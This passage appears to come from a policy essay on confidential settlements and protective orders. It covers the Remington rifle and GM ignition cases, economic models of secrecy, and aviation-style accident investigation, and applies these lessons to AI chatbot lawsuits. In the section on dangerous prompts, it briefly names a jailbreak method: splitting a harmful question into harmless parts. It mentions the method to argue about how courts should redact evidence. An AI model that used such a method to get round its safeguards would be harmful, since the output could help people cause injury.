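In this model the later plaintiff is already hurt, and secrecy costs him only compensation. Advocates of disclosure go further and claim that secrecy causes new injuries. Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor and the best-known defender of confidentiality, objected that they had only anecdotes. Zitrin replied that at some point anecdotes form a pattern, and cited 245 cases over side-mounted gas tanks on General Motors pickup trucks, many of which had ended in secret settlements. But a count of lawsuits cannot show that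 secrecy caused any particular injury. Showing that requires knowing what was in the hidden files and what people would have done with the information. Two cases have records good enough to attempt this.

### The Remington Model 700

On October 23, 2000, during a family hunting trip in Montana, Barbara Barber released the safety on a Remington Model 700 rifle to unload it. The rifle fired, though she says her hand was nowhere near the trigger. The bullet went through a horse trailer and killed her nine-year-old son Gus, who had just moved to the other side of it.

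Her husband spent the next eleven years finding out why, and he gave his explanation under oath in *Declaration of Richard Barber in Support of His Motion to Intervene* (Barber, 2011). The trigger mechanism contains a small loose part, the connector, which supports the piece that holds back the firing pin. Each shot separates the connector from the trigger, and dirt or a metal burr in the gap can keep the connector from returning to its place. The rifle may then fire as soon as someone releases the safety. Remington called this "fire on safety release." On rifles made before late February 1982, a lock also held the bolt shut while the safety was on, so owners had to release the safety to unload. Remington has denied that the rifle is defective, and in 2010 it said that the Model 700 had been "free of any defect since it was first produced" (quoted in Rossbach, Radon and colleagues, 2012,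 *Brief in Support of Richard Barber's Motion to Unseal Aleksich Court Filings*).

Another Montana family had gone through something very similar twelve years earlier. When Brock Aleksich, who was 13, released the safety on the family's Model 700, the rifle fired, and the shot went through both legs of his 14-year-old brother Brent. The family sued in 1991. A few weeks before the trial, according to Barber, Remington told the family's lawyer that it had found eight to twelve boxes of documents he had requested at least three years before. The lawyer asked the judge to penalize the company. On March 28, 1995, the day after the trial was due to start, the case settled, and the family dropped the request for penalties as part of the deal. In May the judge sealed the whole file.

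The judge apparently never meant the file to stay sealed. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Partially Granting Barber's Motion to Unseal* (2012), he lifted the seal on almost everything that December, but that order was itself sealed, and the entire file remained sealed until 2012. Barber gives a slightly different account, saying that a clerk let him read papers from the file several times from 2001 on and that he learned it was sealed only when he came back in 2005. When he asked the court to open what was still sealed, Remington argued that this would undermine the settlement. The court released everything except the settlement agreement and the amount.

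Remington knew of the problem long before either shooting. By Barber's account, the engineer who designed the trigger recommended in 1948 that a part be added to block it, and did so again in 1978 and 1982. *Trove of internal documents show Remington knew about flawed trigger* (2016) reports that, according to company papers released that year, officials rejected several internal proposals for a recall, even after Remington's own field tests had revealed the problem. The Aleksich family's lawyer had much of the evidence by 1995. No federal safety agency was likely to ask for it, because federal law keeps the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) from regulating guns. The allegation was public, however. A 1994 *Business Week* article about the Model 700 counted dozens of lawsuits, and by the time Gus died there were more than 80.

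"Had there not been secrecy, Gus might be alive," his father told Engstrom and colleagues. "Might" seems right, because disclosure could have saved Gus only by leading to a recall or to a warning prominent enough to reach his parents. Barber had looked into the rifle before buying it and had not found the allegations, even though a national magazine had printed them, so an open court file in Butte would probably not have reached him by itself. The rifle was also 28 years old, according to CBS News' *A Deadly Flaw?*, so a better trigger on new rifles would not have made it safer.

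Barber's later success makes that more plausible. He obtained some of the Aleksich evidence because the family's lawyer had apparently passed it to plaintiffs in another case before the judge sealed the file. He took what he had learned to reporters and to Remington's chief executive. In 2002 the company offered, for a small fee, to remove the bolt lock from older rifles, of which it had made about 2.5 million. If someone had won that offer in 1996, Barbara Barber might have been able to unload her rifle with the safety on. In 2006 Remington also introduced a trigger without the loose connector, though it kept selling the old one. The documents only partly explain these changes, since Barber was also a bereaved father with a lawsuit and national television coverage.

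Secrecy also harmed other people. After a documentary in 2010, Barber heard from a couple whose son had nearly died because their Model 700 fired when the safety was released. They hadn't known the rifle's history, and by then it was too late for them to sue. Nobody knows how many people these rifles have killed. Arthur Bryant of Public Justice, a nonprofit law firm that represented Barber, knew of at least 130 lawsuits by 2010 but told Corporate Crime Reporter that protective orders made it impossible to count the deaths.

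### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and some other General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of position on the road, stalling the engine and cutting power to the airbags. GM eventually linked the fault to 124 deaths and 275 injuries. A regulator, NHTSA, had the power to act in this case, so the question is whether it would have acted sooner if it had seen the evidence.

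Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in Georgia in March 2010 when her Cobalt stalled on a wet highway and slid into oncoming traffic. She at first appeared to have lost control of the car. Her parents sued GM in June 2011, and that December Judge Kathryn Tanksley approved a protective order, which both sides had agreed to, covering whatever GM marked confidential in good faith. Tanksley later told Reuters, in an investigation that Claims Journal republished, "The role of litigation is not to regulate GM."

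The parents' lawyer, Lance Cooper, needed 18 months of requests and a court order to get GM's records, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Why Civil Litigation Matters to Safety*. The records showed that in 2005 a GM engineer had proposed a fix costing less than a dollar per car, which the company rejected as too expensive and not effective enough. Cooper also found that between 2005 and 2008 GM had modified the switch to keep it from slipping, without telling drivers of the older cars.

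The Meltons wanted to warn people, but Cooper feared their case would suffer if he challenged the protective order and NHTSA then found no defect. This is the conflict Zitrin described, and Cooper put his clients first. GM paid them $5 million in September 2013, and five months later it recalled about 600,000 cars. Cooper thought the recall was too small and, with his clients' money secured, deliberately broke the order by sending NHTSA the evidence. NHTSA, Congress and federal prosecutors all investigated, relying heavily on the Melton documents, and the recall grew to 2.6 million cars.

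Kevin Vincent, NHTSA's chief counsel at the time, told Reuters that confidentiality in the Melton case had "stymied" the agency. "We could have acted sooner," he said.

Vincent had some reason to blame the court, because NHTSA had missed chances of its own. It had received complaints about stalling in 2003 and about airbags in 2004. Outside investigators working for the agency pointed to the ignition in reports they finished in 2006 and 2007, according to Lincoln Daily News, and one team found at least six complaints about it in NHTSA's database. But the agency's staff misunderstood how the airbags worked and didn't make the connection. In 2015 the Transportation Department put most of the blame on GM but also found that NHTSA had failed several times, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Facing The Music Over Role In 2014 GM Ignition Recall Crisis* (2015). Having overlooked its investigators'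 reports, NHTSA might have overlooked a letter from Cooper too. But Cooper had proof, which the agency lacked, that GM's engineers knew about the fault and had changed the part. NHTSA acted within months of seeing that proof.

The dates also limit how many lives an earlier letter could have saved. Cooper cited evidence he had seen up to a year before he wrote, so the protective order probably delayed NHTSA by about a year, while the switch was on the road for more than ten. While the Melton case was under way, another Cobalt driver died in Quebec with the switch out of position and the airbags undeployed. The evidence is fairly strong that an earlier letter could have prevented late deaths like that one, though even a prompt recall takes months to reach every car. Lifting this order could not have saved people who died before Cooper had the documents.

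Earlier settlements may have done more damage. Public Justice's *The Human Toll of Court Secrecy* argues that GM had been quietly settling suits over the switch since at least 2005, and that with open records "we would have known of the problem years earlier." If the earlier files held what Cooper found, this would be the strongest point against secrecy in the whole affair. The files may not have held it, since he noticed something many lawyers would have missed. According to The Truth About Cars, Judge Furman, who was hearing later suits against GM, wrote in 2015 that plaintiffs might eventually prove the settlements had helped some people at GM hide the defect, but he did not find that they had proved it.

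The case of the Yamaha Rhino, an off-road vehicle, shows how much a regulator can do just by knowing that lawsuits exist. After his ten-year-old daughter died in a Rhino in 2007, John Sand, a house painter, used a law library's computer to find more than a dozen suits against Yamaha and sent the details to the CPSC. The agency subpoenaed the company and eventually received a hard drive and 62 DVDs, including papers that had been under protective orders. In March 2009 Yamaha agreed to repair more than 100,000 vehicles, and the agency's staff later noted that crashes had "decreased noticeably." The protective orders had not blocked the subpoena, but the agency had not asked for the papers before Sand wrote because it had seen no clear pattern in the crashes.

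### How secrecy can lower the safety of a product

Remington and GM already had a dangerous product and had to decide whether to go on with it. Daughety and Reinganum modeled that decision in *Secrecy and Safety* (2005). A single firm sells a product over two periods. In the first, it spends an amount *t* on a technology whose safety, θ, nobody yet knows. θ is the probability that a customer uses the product without being hurt. Some customers are hurt and complain. Only the firm sees all the complaints, so only it can work out θ.

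In the second period the firm either keeps the technology or spends *t* again on a new one, whose expected safety is the average, μ. Under openness, customers can also find out how safe the old technology proved to be. With N customers and a total loss of L per injury, keeping the old technology leads to losses of N(1 − θ)L. Replacing it leads to expected losses of N(1 − μ)L, plus the cost *t*. The firm therefore keeps the old technology only if

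θ > μ − t/(N·L).

L includes losses that victims never recover from the firm. The firm takes even these into account, because customers who know the risk will pay less for the product.

If μ = 0.90, N = 1,000, L = $100,000 and t = $5 million, then t/(N·L) is 0.05 and the cut-off is 0.85. At that level of safety, the old technology injures 150 people at a cost of $15 million. A new one would injure 100 people on average, at a cost of $10 million, and switching to it would cost another $5 million, so the two choices cost the same. If the old technology is any more dangerous than that, the firm replaces it.

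Confidentiality lowers the cut-off by reducing L. In the model, L = δ + λK, where δ is the harm to the victim, λ is the chance that the victim can prove what caused it, and K is what the two sides together spend on negotiating a settlement. Victims bound by confidentiality can't pool their evidence, so λ is lower. The smaller L makes t/(N·L) larger, which lowers the cut-off. The figures for δ, λ and K below are invented to fit the example.

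| | Openness | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| δ, harm to the victim | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| λ, chance of proving the cause | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| K, both sides' settlement costs | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| L = δ + λK | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| t/(N·L) | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Cut-off, μ − t/(N·L) | 0.850 | 0.844 |

A firm whose technology has a safety of 0.847 would replace it under openness but keep it under confidentiality. The old technology causes 153 injuries per thousand customers, while a new one would cause 100 on average. Secrecy changes the decision only for firms between 0.844 and 0.850, and only because it lowers L by reducing what the two sides spend on settling claims. The firm also pays fewer victims, but in this version of the model that saving is cancelled, because customers can infer the product's safety from its price and pay less for it when they expect less compensation.

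Buyers can infer safety from price in this way only if the firm has another profitable use for its technology. A firm with a safe product can then charge a high price and accept fewer sales, while a firm with a dangerous product would lose too much by copying it. Safer products therefore sell less, and the average safety of what people buy falls even if λ stays the same.

If the firm has no such alternative, safe and dangerous products sell at the same price and the cut-off falls further, which is much closer to what advocates of disclosure fear. Suppose safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.80 and 1, and that $65,000 of the $90,000 loss falls on the victim and $25,000 on the firm. A firm with the worst possible technology gives up only $6,500 per unit in price, because customers assume average safety, and it expects to pay $5,000 per unit in claims and legal costs. Keeping the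 technology therefore costs $11,500 per unit and replacing it costs $14,000, so the firm keeps a product that will injure 200 people in every thousand. Under openness, keeping it would cost $20,000 and replacing it $15,000, so the firm would switch.

Daughety and Reinganum do not conclude that courts should ban secrecy. If only buyers get hurt and they can infer safety from the price, the firm picks the same cut-off as a well-meaning planner with the same information, with or without secrecy, and secrecy can even leave everyone better off. The result changes when products also hurt bystanders, such as Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle when a Tesla on Autopilot killed her. Bystanders have no part in setting the price, and because the firm doesn't bear all of their losses, it keeps dangerous technology too long with or without secrecy. Secrecy can occasionally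 help bystanders if wary customers buy less of the product, but Daughety and Reinganum think secrecy is unlikely to be better for everyone once bystanders are counted.

### Products that change every week

Not all of the model's assumptions suit AI products. It has a single seller, whereas AI companies have rivals, and competition might push a company toward openness if customers became suspicious. The model also leaves out one of the main benefits of disclosure, which is that other firms can learn from a company's failures. It has no equivalent of Calder's rival, which shortens its drug records in the same way.

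The model also assumes strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. It is unsettled whether AI companies face strict liability. A court has said only that a chatbot may count as a product, and carmakers can still put much of the blame on the driver. The assumption that openness is expensive to prove fits AI companies much better, because outsiders can't easily check that a company has disclosed all its settlements. AI companies also tend to know more about failures than their customers do, since they often hold the chat logs or crash data.

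Weekly updates make the biggest difference. If a software patch costs $50,000 instead of $5 million, the cut-off in the example rises to 0.8995, and confidentiality lowers it by less than 0.0001. A firm would make a repair that cheap with or without secrecy, provided it knew what to repair. Secrecy matters more when the remedy is expensive, such as retraining an AI system or withdrawing a popular feature. In the model, customers can also see whether the firm has replaced its technology, but Calder's users can't tell whether last night's update fixed the step that confused two drugs.

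Updates also make old evidence less useful. Remington used the same loose connector for decades, so documents from 1995 still described rifles that people owned in 2000. By the time a lawsuit over an AI product reaches discovery, the company may have updated the product many times since the harm occurred. The documents would then help current users only if the fault had survived those updates, as Calder's shortening step easily could.

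## The case for confidentiality: settlement, privacy and trade secrets

Arthur Miller made the best-known case for confidentiality in a 1991 *Harvard Law Review* article. He believed that judges already had enough discretion to protect private material and release what the public needed. Fifteen years later, he wrote to The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, to ask whether its draft guidelines, which leaned toward openness, were "a solution in search of a problem" (*Selected Public Commentary on The Sedona Guidelines*, 2006).

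Other defenders of confidentiality were mostly opposing the Sunshine in Litigation Act, which members of Congress have introduced in various forms since 1991. Under the 2009 version, a federal judge could approve a protective order only after finding that it would hide nothing relevant to public health or safety, or that the need for confidentiality outweighed the public's interest. Grossman (2008), in *'Sunshine' Should Not Trump Privacy in Civil Litigation*, attacked the bill for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Kravitz (2009), in *Statement of the Honorable Mark R. Kravitz*, opposed it on behalf of the committees that draft the federal court rules. He was a federal judge who, as a lawyer, had represented media companies seeking access to court proceedings.

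Those committees belong to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body. According to U.S. Courts' *Federal Judiciary Opposes Bill Involving Discovery and Settlements*, Kravitz told Congress in 2008 that the Conference opposed the bill. In 2009 he said, more precisely, that the committees opposed it and that the Conference had taken no formal position on its details.

### Courts and regulators

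Miller thought courts exist only to resolve disputes. He wrote that other parts of government are "far better equipped" to identify hazards and warn people about them, and that judges who took on that job would resolve disputes more slowly.

Kravitz explained that lawyers usually ask for a protective order before they exchange any documents, so the judge would have nothing to review. Kravitz added that even if the documents did arrive, a large case could contain 50 million pages, and a judge working without the lawyers or their experts would probably miss the page that mattered. The lawyers suing OpenAI expect terabytes of documents, a similar volume or more.

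This is a good argument against making judges look for hazards, but a much weaker one for silencing someone who has already found one. Lance Cooper had found the evidence about GM's ignition switch, but a protective order kept him from giving it to NHTSA, the specialist agency Miller had in mind. As Grossman describes the bill, it would also have stopped courts from enforcing orders that keep discovery material from government agencies. He opposed that part too, though it would have taken little of a judge's time. Anyone who relies on regulators to protect the public has a reason to want it.

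The argument also holds only if there is a regulator with enough power. Gun owners had no such regulator, and no federal agency does for chatbots what NHTSA does for cars.

### What claimants would lose

Grossman treats silence as one term in a bargain. Just as a manufacturer charges more for a product with a longer warranty, a claimant who can't offer silence will get less of something else, usually money. The company also has less reason to settle, and if it doesn't, the claimant may be out of work with medical bills to pay while the case moves slowly through the courts. Some critics of secrecy accept part of this argument. Bachar, in *A Duty to Disclose Social Injustice Torts*, quotes the legal philosopher David Luban as saying that a ban on secrecy "may cost plaintiffs money," and that a weak plaintiff might get no serious offer without it.

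Some of that money comes at the expense of other victims who never learn that they have a claim, as the economic models of secrecy predict. Many claimants also dislike agreeing to secrecy. Bachar (2025), in *Just Tort Settlements*, gave a product injury case to 500 Americans and a sexual harassment case to another 500, and asked how likely they would be to accept various settlements. In both cases, people were more willing to accept a public settlement than a confidential one. Higher offers still made them more likely to settle, even confidentially. The participants were imagining a lawsuit and had no real injury or bills, so the experiment may overstate how much claimants care about speaking out.

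The plaintiffs' lawyers' association AAJ and the nonprofit law firm Public Justice (2025) repeat the complaint that injured clients accept secrecy because they can't afford to wait. But the complaint also supports Grossman's argument, since such a client is worse off if the law makes her wait.

### A bargain with four other patients in the background

In *Illuminating Secrecy*, Moss (2007) accepts that companies value silence and will pay for it, but denies that a ban on secrecy would necessarily lead to fewer settlements. Ruth Doyle's claim against Calder, with invented figures, shows why.

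Suppose the plaintiff would receive $400,000 from Calder if she won at trial, both sides put her chances at 50 percent, and a trial would cost each of them $50,000. She should accept anything above $150,000, her expected award of $200,000 minus her costs. If nobody else had a claim, Calder would pay up to $250,000, the expected award plus its own costs.

Four other patients in this example also took a wrong dose. Each claim would cost Calder $100,000, and the patients are more likely to sue if they hear about Doyle's case.

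| | Trial | Open settlement | Confidential settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each of the four sues | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Average cost to Calder of their claims | $200,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| Most that Calder would pay Doyle | | $330,000 | $410,000 |
| Least that Doyle would accept | | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Payment if they split the difference | | $240,000 | $280,000 |

A trial would cost Calder $450,000 on average, including later claims. The most Calder would pay Doyle to settle is that amount minus the cost of the later claims that would still follow a settlement. A ban on secrecy costs Doyle $40,000 here, as Grossman would expect, but the case still settles.

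A ban on confidential settlements can force a trial if the two sides disagree about the plaintiff's chances. Suppose Doyle, the plaintiff, thinks she has a 90 percent chance of winning, and Calder thinks she has a 40 percent chance. Doyle wants at least $310,000. Calder would pay up to $370,000 for a confidential settlement but only $290,000 for an open one, so they can settle only if the settlement is confidential.

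Moss points out that secrecy contributes to such disagreements by hiding what similar claims have settled for. If earlier settlements were public and Doyle lowered her estimate to 80 percent, she would accept $270,000, and an open settlement would become possible again. Published settlement amounts might also discourage people with worthless claims from suing.

A premium for silence is also easy to misjudge. *Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) models a claimant who doesn't know whether the defendant faces other victims, while the defendant does. If Doyle suspects there are ten others and demands $500,000 for her silence, Calder will refuse because it knows there are four. Secrecy can also lead claimants to accept settlements they would reject if they knew more. In Bachar's experiment, people were less willing to settle with a company that had harmed others before, whether or not the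 deal was confidential. If Calder's past settlements are secret, Doyle may not know that it has harmed others.

Moss argues that no ban could effectively reach settlements made before anyone files a lawsuit, so a company that wants silence would try to settle before then. He counts this as a benefit because early settlements save legal costs. But it could be the worst outcome for safety learning, since there would be no complaint for the public to read and no discovery to find the cause.

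Moss also expects a ban to affect large and small claims differently. A company that fears a headline about one huge payment would resist settling its biggest case openly, while a company that fears looking like a habitual offender might fight the small ones. He concludes that nobody can predict the net effect from theory, and that economics therefore gives no reason to oppose a ban. Engstrom et al. (2025) found that cases in Los Angeles continued to settle after California restricted secrecy.

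### Private material in discovery

Discovery can reach almost anything relevant to a case, including the private affairs of people who are not part of it. Partly for this reason, the Supreme Court unanimously let a judge forbid a newspaper to publish what it had learned in discovery in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984). Defense lawyers say that this protection makes companies cooperate. Morrison (2007), a past president of the business group Lawyers for Civil Justice, told the Senate that he had worked on hundreds of cases that ended well because both sides knew their information would stay confidential.

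Calder has to produce relevant documents whether or not it wants to cooperate, and a judge can punish it for refusing. A protective order can speed this up, because the company can hand over documents without checking every page for secrets. But GM had a protective order in the Melton case, and Cooper still had to fight for the records.

Miller's better argument, which Grossman quotes from the 1991 article, is that if judges could not easily protect documents, they might refuse to order companies to produce them. Doyle's lawyer would then never see the error reports, and nobody outside Calder would find the software step that confused the two drugs. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants more disclosure, because evidence that no one obtains can't be released later.

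But the argument is about getting companies to hand over documents, and in practice the secrecy often extends to court filings. Public Justice's *Support for Professor Freeman Engstrom's Suggestion for a New Federal Rule* (2026) criticizes blanket protective orders because they often let the parties file anything stamped "confidential" under seal, when sealing a court filing should require a stricter test. According to Law360's *Fed. Judges Say They Need Autonomy On Sealing Orders*, Judge Richard Story, who defended judges' discretion before Congress, admitted that a busy judge may sign an agreed order without looking at it closely.

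### Untested allegations and public complaints

Miller accused reformers of treating "a handful of documents taken out of context" as proof of wrongdoing. He wanted the material tested through cross-examination and the rules of evidence before anyone released it.

But a settlement stops the process he wanted to wait for. It also leaves the complaint, the least tested document, public while hiding the files that might refute it. If Calder's records showed that Doyle had misread a correct answer, secrecy would hurt Calder.

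Publicity may also attract other claims. Grossman expected lawyers to sue mainly to fish for documents, or to bring weak cases against companies that would pay a little to avoid exposure. He also saw a conflict of interest, since a client may want to settle early while her lawyer wants to keep looking for evidence to use in the next case. He allowed that follow-on lawsuits are not necessarily bad, and the four other patients are an example, since they also took the wrong dose. To the extent that large payments attract weak claims, a court could keep the amount secret and release the rest. Levmore and Fagan (2018), in *Semi-Confidential Settlement in Civil, Criminal, and Sexual Assault Cases*, argue that in some settings this is better than either full secrecy or full openness.

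Kravitz thought the public usually had enough information already. He noted that 503 of the 1,270 sealed settlements in the study by Reagan and colleagues had some feature that might concern public safety, such as a product liability claim or a death. In a follow-up, researchers found that the complaints in cases with a potential hazard all identified the risk, its source and the alleged harm. Many of the product complaints also named the defective part or described how it had failed. The rules committees also looked at the best-known examples of hidden hazards and concluded that the public had learned enough from court papers and news reports to protect itself.

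This view is hard to reconcile with Miller's. He warned against assuming that the allegations in a complaint are true, while Kravitz relied on those allegations to warn the public. Both can be right only if people should act on a warning that may be false, and many people won't act on one. Others, like Richard Barber, will look for a warning and miss it.

The study also covers only settlements filed under seal in federal court, and Kravitz himself said that most settlements are never filed. Still, he has a point about chatbots, since other developers learned at once from the families' complaints that something had gone wrong, though not why the safeguards failed.

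### Chat logs, model weights and dangerous prompts

Privacy is a stronger objection to disclosure in chatbot lawsuits than in most lawsuits over cars. A teenager may write thousands of messages to a chatbot about friends, sex, family quarrels and despair, and the company will want to use all of them. OpenAI has already used Adam Raine's messages in its defense.

Something similar happened to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device sold in the early 1970s. The defendants demanded details of their sexual histories, and some women dropped their claims or never brought them, according to Meisen-Vehrs in *Opening Medical Settlements for the Public Good*. She argues that courts should lean toward secrecy in medical cases when both sides want it.

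Redaction (blacking out parts of a document) can hide a name, and outsiders rarely need the name to learn from a failure. Bachar would require some plaintiffs to disclose facts of public value but not details that identify them. *US Judiciary Moves to Bolster Privacy Protections in Federal Court Filings* (The Law Reporters, 2026) reports that a federal rules panel voted in June 2026 to seek comments on requiring pseudonyms for minors. A pseudonym works only if the family uses it from the start. Once newspapers have named a dead child, nobody can make his chat log anonymous. Even if he is never named, friends may recognize him from a few messages.

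Much of what other developers need is less intimate, such as how often the system flagged a risk of suicide, what it did next, and whether its safeguards weakened as the conversation grew longer. A company could release those facts without releasing any of the child's messages, though outsiders would have to trust whoever compiled them. A researcher who wants to see how the bot's replies changed from week to week needs the conversation itself, so redaction can't help. Other users' chats raise a further problem, since those people never chose to be part of a lawsuit.

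Commercial secrets are often easier to separate from the safety lesson. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its answers. Anyone who has them can run the model and may be able to remove its safeguards, so Miller's warning that nobody can restore a secret once it is out applies well to weights. But a court can withhold the weights and still release the results of experts' tests of the model. Training data may contain copyrighted books and personal information, but a short description of what the company left out or failed to check may be enough to convey the lesson.

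When the safety lesson is itself the trade secret, redaction cannot protect one and disclose the other, so someone has to choose between the commercial interest and the safety interest. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most states' laws, extends protection to the knowledge that a process does not work, if a company put enough effort into finding that out to make the knowledge valuable. Calder might claim that its discovery about shortened drug records is such a secret, because a rival would otherwise have to pay to discover the same thing. If a judge redacts the cause on that ground, the rival's users will keep getting double doses.

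Some evidence could also help people do harm. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Sealing Fate* (2021) warned that technical details from discovery could become "a roadmap to hackers." The warning concerned companies' computer systems, but it applies at least as well to a lawsuit over a chatbot that helped someone make a poison. The exact prompts would let others repeat the failure, and the chatbot's answers might too. A judge could black out both and release only a general account, such as that the safeguards failed when the user split a dangerous question into harmless parts. But if the trick is simple, a general account is enough for an attacker to repeat it. Delaying release until the company has fixed the fault helps, unless other models share the fault or people have already downloaded the model's weights.

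This objection applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. Nobody gains by tricking Calder's assistant into doubling their own dose of blood thinner, and nobody would gain by deliberately causing most other accidents either.

Some families will want confidentiality for themselves. Megan Garcia and the Raines chose to speak publicly, but a family that could not bear to see a child's messages in the news might settle before suing or never make a claim, and no list of AI lawsuits would include them. If a rule exposed such families, they might not complain even privately, so the public could learn nothing more and the company could learn less. Their wish for privacy is a good reason for the company to promise never to name the child or release the messages, but it does not justify requiring the family to promise never to speak to a regulator.

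## The case for learning outside the courts: the aviation model

Arthur Miller thought that specialist agencies were better than judges at finding hazards, and civil aviation has had such agencies for decades. After an airliner crashes, the victims' families sue, and most of them settle confidentially. But engineers at rival manufacturers can still learn why the plane crashed, because a government investigator normally publishes the cause.

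Supporters of this model think lawsuits are a poor way to learn even when nobody hides anything. Somebody usually has to be hurt before a suit can begin, so lawsuits don't cover near misses. A suit can end when the two sides agree on a sum, whether or not they have found the cause. And anyone who may have made a mistake has a reason to keep quiet about it. Supporters therefore want a separate body to find out what went wrong, while the courts decide who pays.

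### Investigators who do not assign blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs civil aviation, sets the international rules for accident investigations. An investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the crash happened leads the work, and European Union law repeats this rule. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. Investigators must keep cockpit voice recordings and witness statements out of lawsuits unless the competent authority decides that the need for disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations.

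The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work in the United States and also investigates selected road crashes, including Walter Huang's. It can't fine a company or ground an aircraft. Because its staff is small, it invites companies and unions that know the equipment to work alongside its investigators as "parties." Parties see the evidence as it comes in but must not release it themselves. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from the Huang investigation for releasing evidence, though Tesla said it had withdrawn.

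The NTSB allows a manufacturer to be a party to an investigation, but not the lawyers suing it. RAND researchers warned in 2000 that this creates a conflict of interest, since the company helping to find the cause of an accident may later have to pay damages for it. The NTSB limits the problem by excluding the parties from its final analysis, although they may propose findings.

Before its final decision, the NTSB usually opens a public docket of interviews, test results and engineering reports. Its report then states a probable cause and makes recommendations. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to any recommendations addressed to it, but it may refuse to follow them.

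A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), keeps the board's reports out of evidence in damages suits over the accident, but courts generally admit the investigators' factual reports. If a similar board for AI had investigated Calder, Ruth Doyle could show a jury its measurements of how often the software confused two drugs, but not its conclusion that this caused her overdose, which she would have to prove again with her own expert. The rule gives companies less to fear from cooperating, though a plaintiff's lawyer can still use the conclusion to work out which documents to request.

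### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in its place.

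A pilot who reports to ASRS within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA later finds a violation. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, does not show that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent, and is the first the FAA has found against the pilot in five years. Accidents and crimes are not covered, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached. It removes the names from all other reports before adding them to its database.

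In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the system. He had entered restricted airspace believing he had clearance, because another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction. Nobody was in danger and no court would have heard of the incident, but the same misunderstanding could kill people in busier airspace.

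This model therefore also relies on confidentiality, to protect the person reporting. NASA keeps Accascina's name secret and publishes what happened in a database and a bulletin called CALLBACK. A confidential settlement often leaves the person's name public and keeps what happened secret. Anyone can look up Doyle's name on the docket, but not what her lawyer learned about the software.

ASRS is voluntary, while the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) combines voluntary reports with compulsory ones. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and some other workers must report listed events within 72 hours. In return, the law protects them under a principle it calls "just culture," which holds that people should not be punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training. The protection doesn't cover gross negligence or deliberate violations.

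The European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years and found that people were filing more reports, and more complete ones, but that countries had trouble putting just culture into practice. In *AI and Data 4 Safety*, Rowan Powel of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls occurrence reporting "enormously effective" and part of the reason deaths have fallen since the 1970s. Aircraft, simulators and collision warnings also improved over those years, and nobody has a good way to work out how many lives the reports saved.

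Reports also do little good if nobody acts on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB found that airliners and helicopters had already come close to each other there 15,214 times since October 2021. The FAA could have seen the pattern before the collision.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The NTSB has already used its methods to investigate an AI system that killed someone. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself with Uber's experimental software, and the employee at the wheel was supposed to watch the road. Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber within two weeks, without filing a lawsuit, and did not disclose the terms.

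But the NTSB was already investigating. In November 2019 it released more than 400 pages of documents, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). They included the agency's 16-page *Vehicle Automation Report*, which explains how the software worked. The NTSB published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), two weeks later. The documents trace the last few seconds before the collision almost step by step.

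| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, from radar | No braking |
| 5.2 | "Other," from lidar (a laser sensor) | The software assumed she was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and "other" in turn | Each change erased the record of her movement |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | The software again assumed she was not moving |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | The software predicted that she would continue along the next lane |
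| 1.5 | "Other," partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, moving into the car's path | Steering around her was no longer possible, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | An alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't track her steady movement across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Smart Cities Dive mistakenly listed "pedestrian" among the labels the software had assigned, an error that readers can correct from the NTSB's record.

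Uber had deliberately added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. By then it was too late to do so, and the car slowed only gently, although hard braking might have made the impact less severe. Volvo's own emergency braking could have helped, but Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving. Uber said the two systems were incompatible at the time, according to Streetsblog USA.

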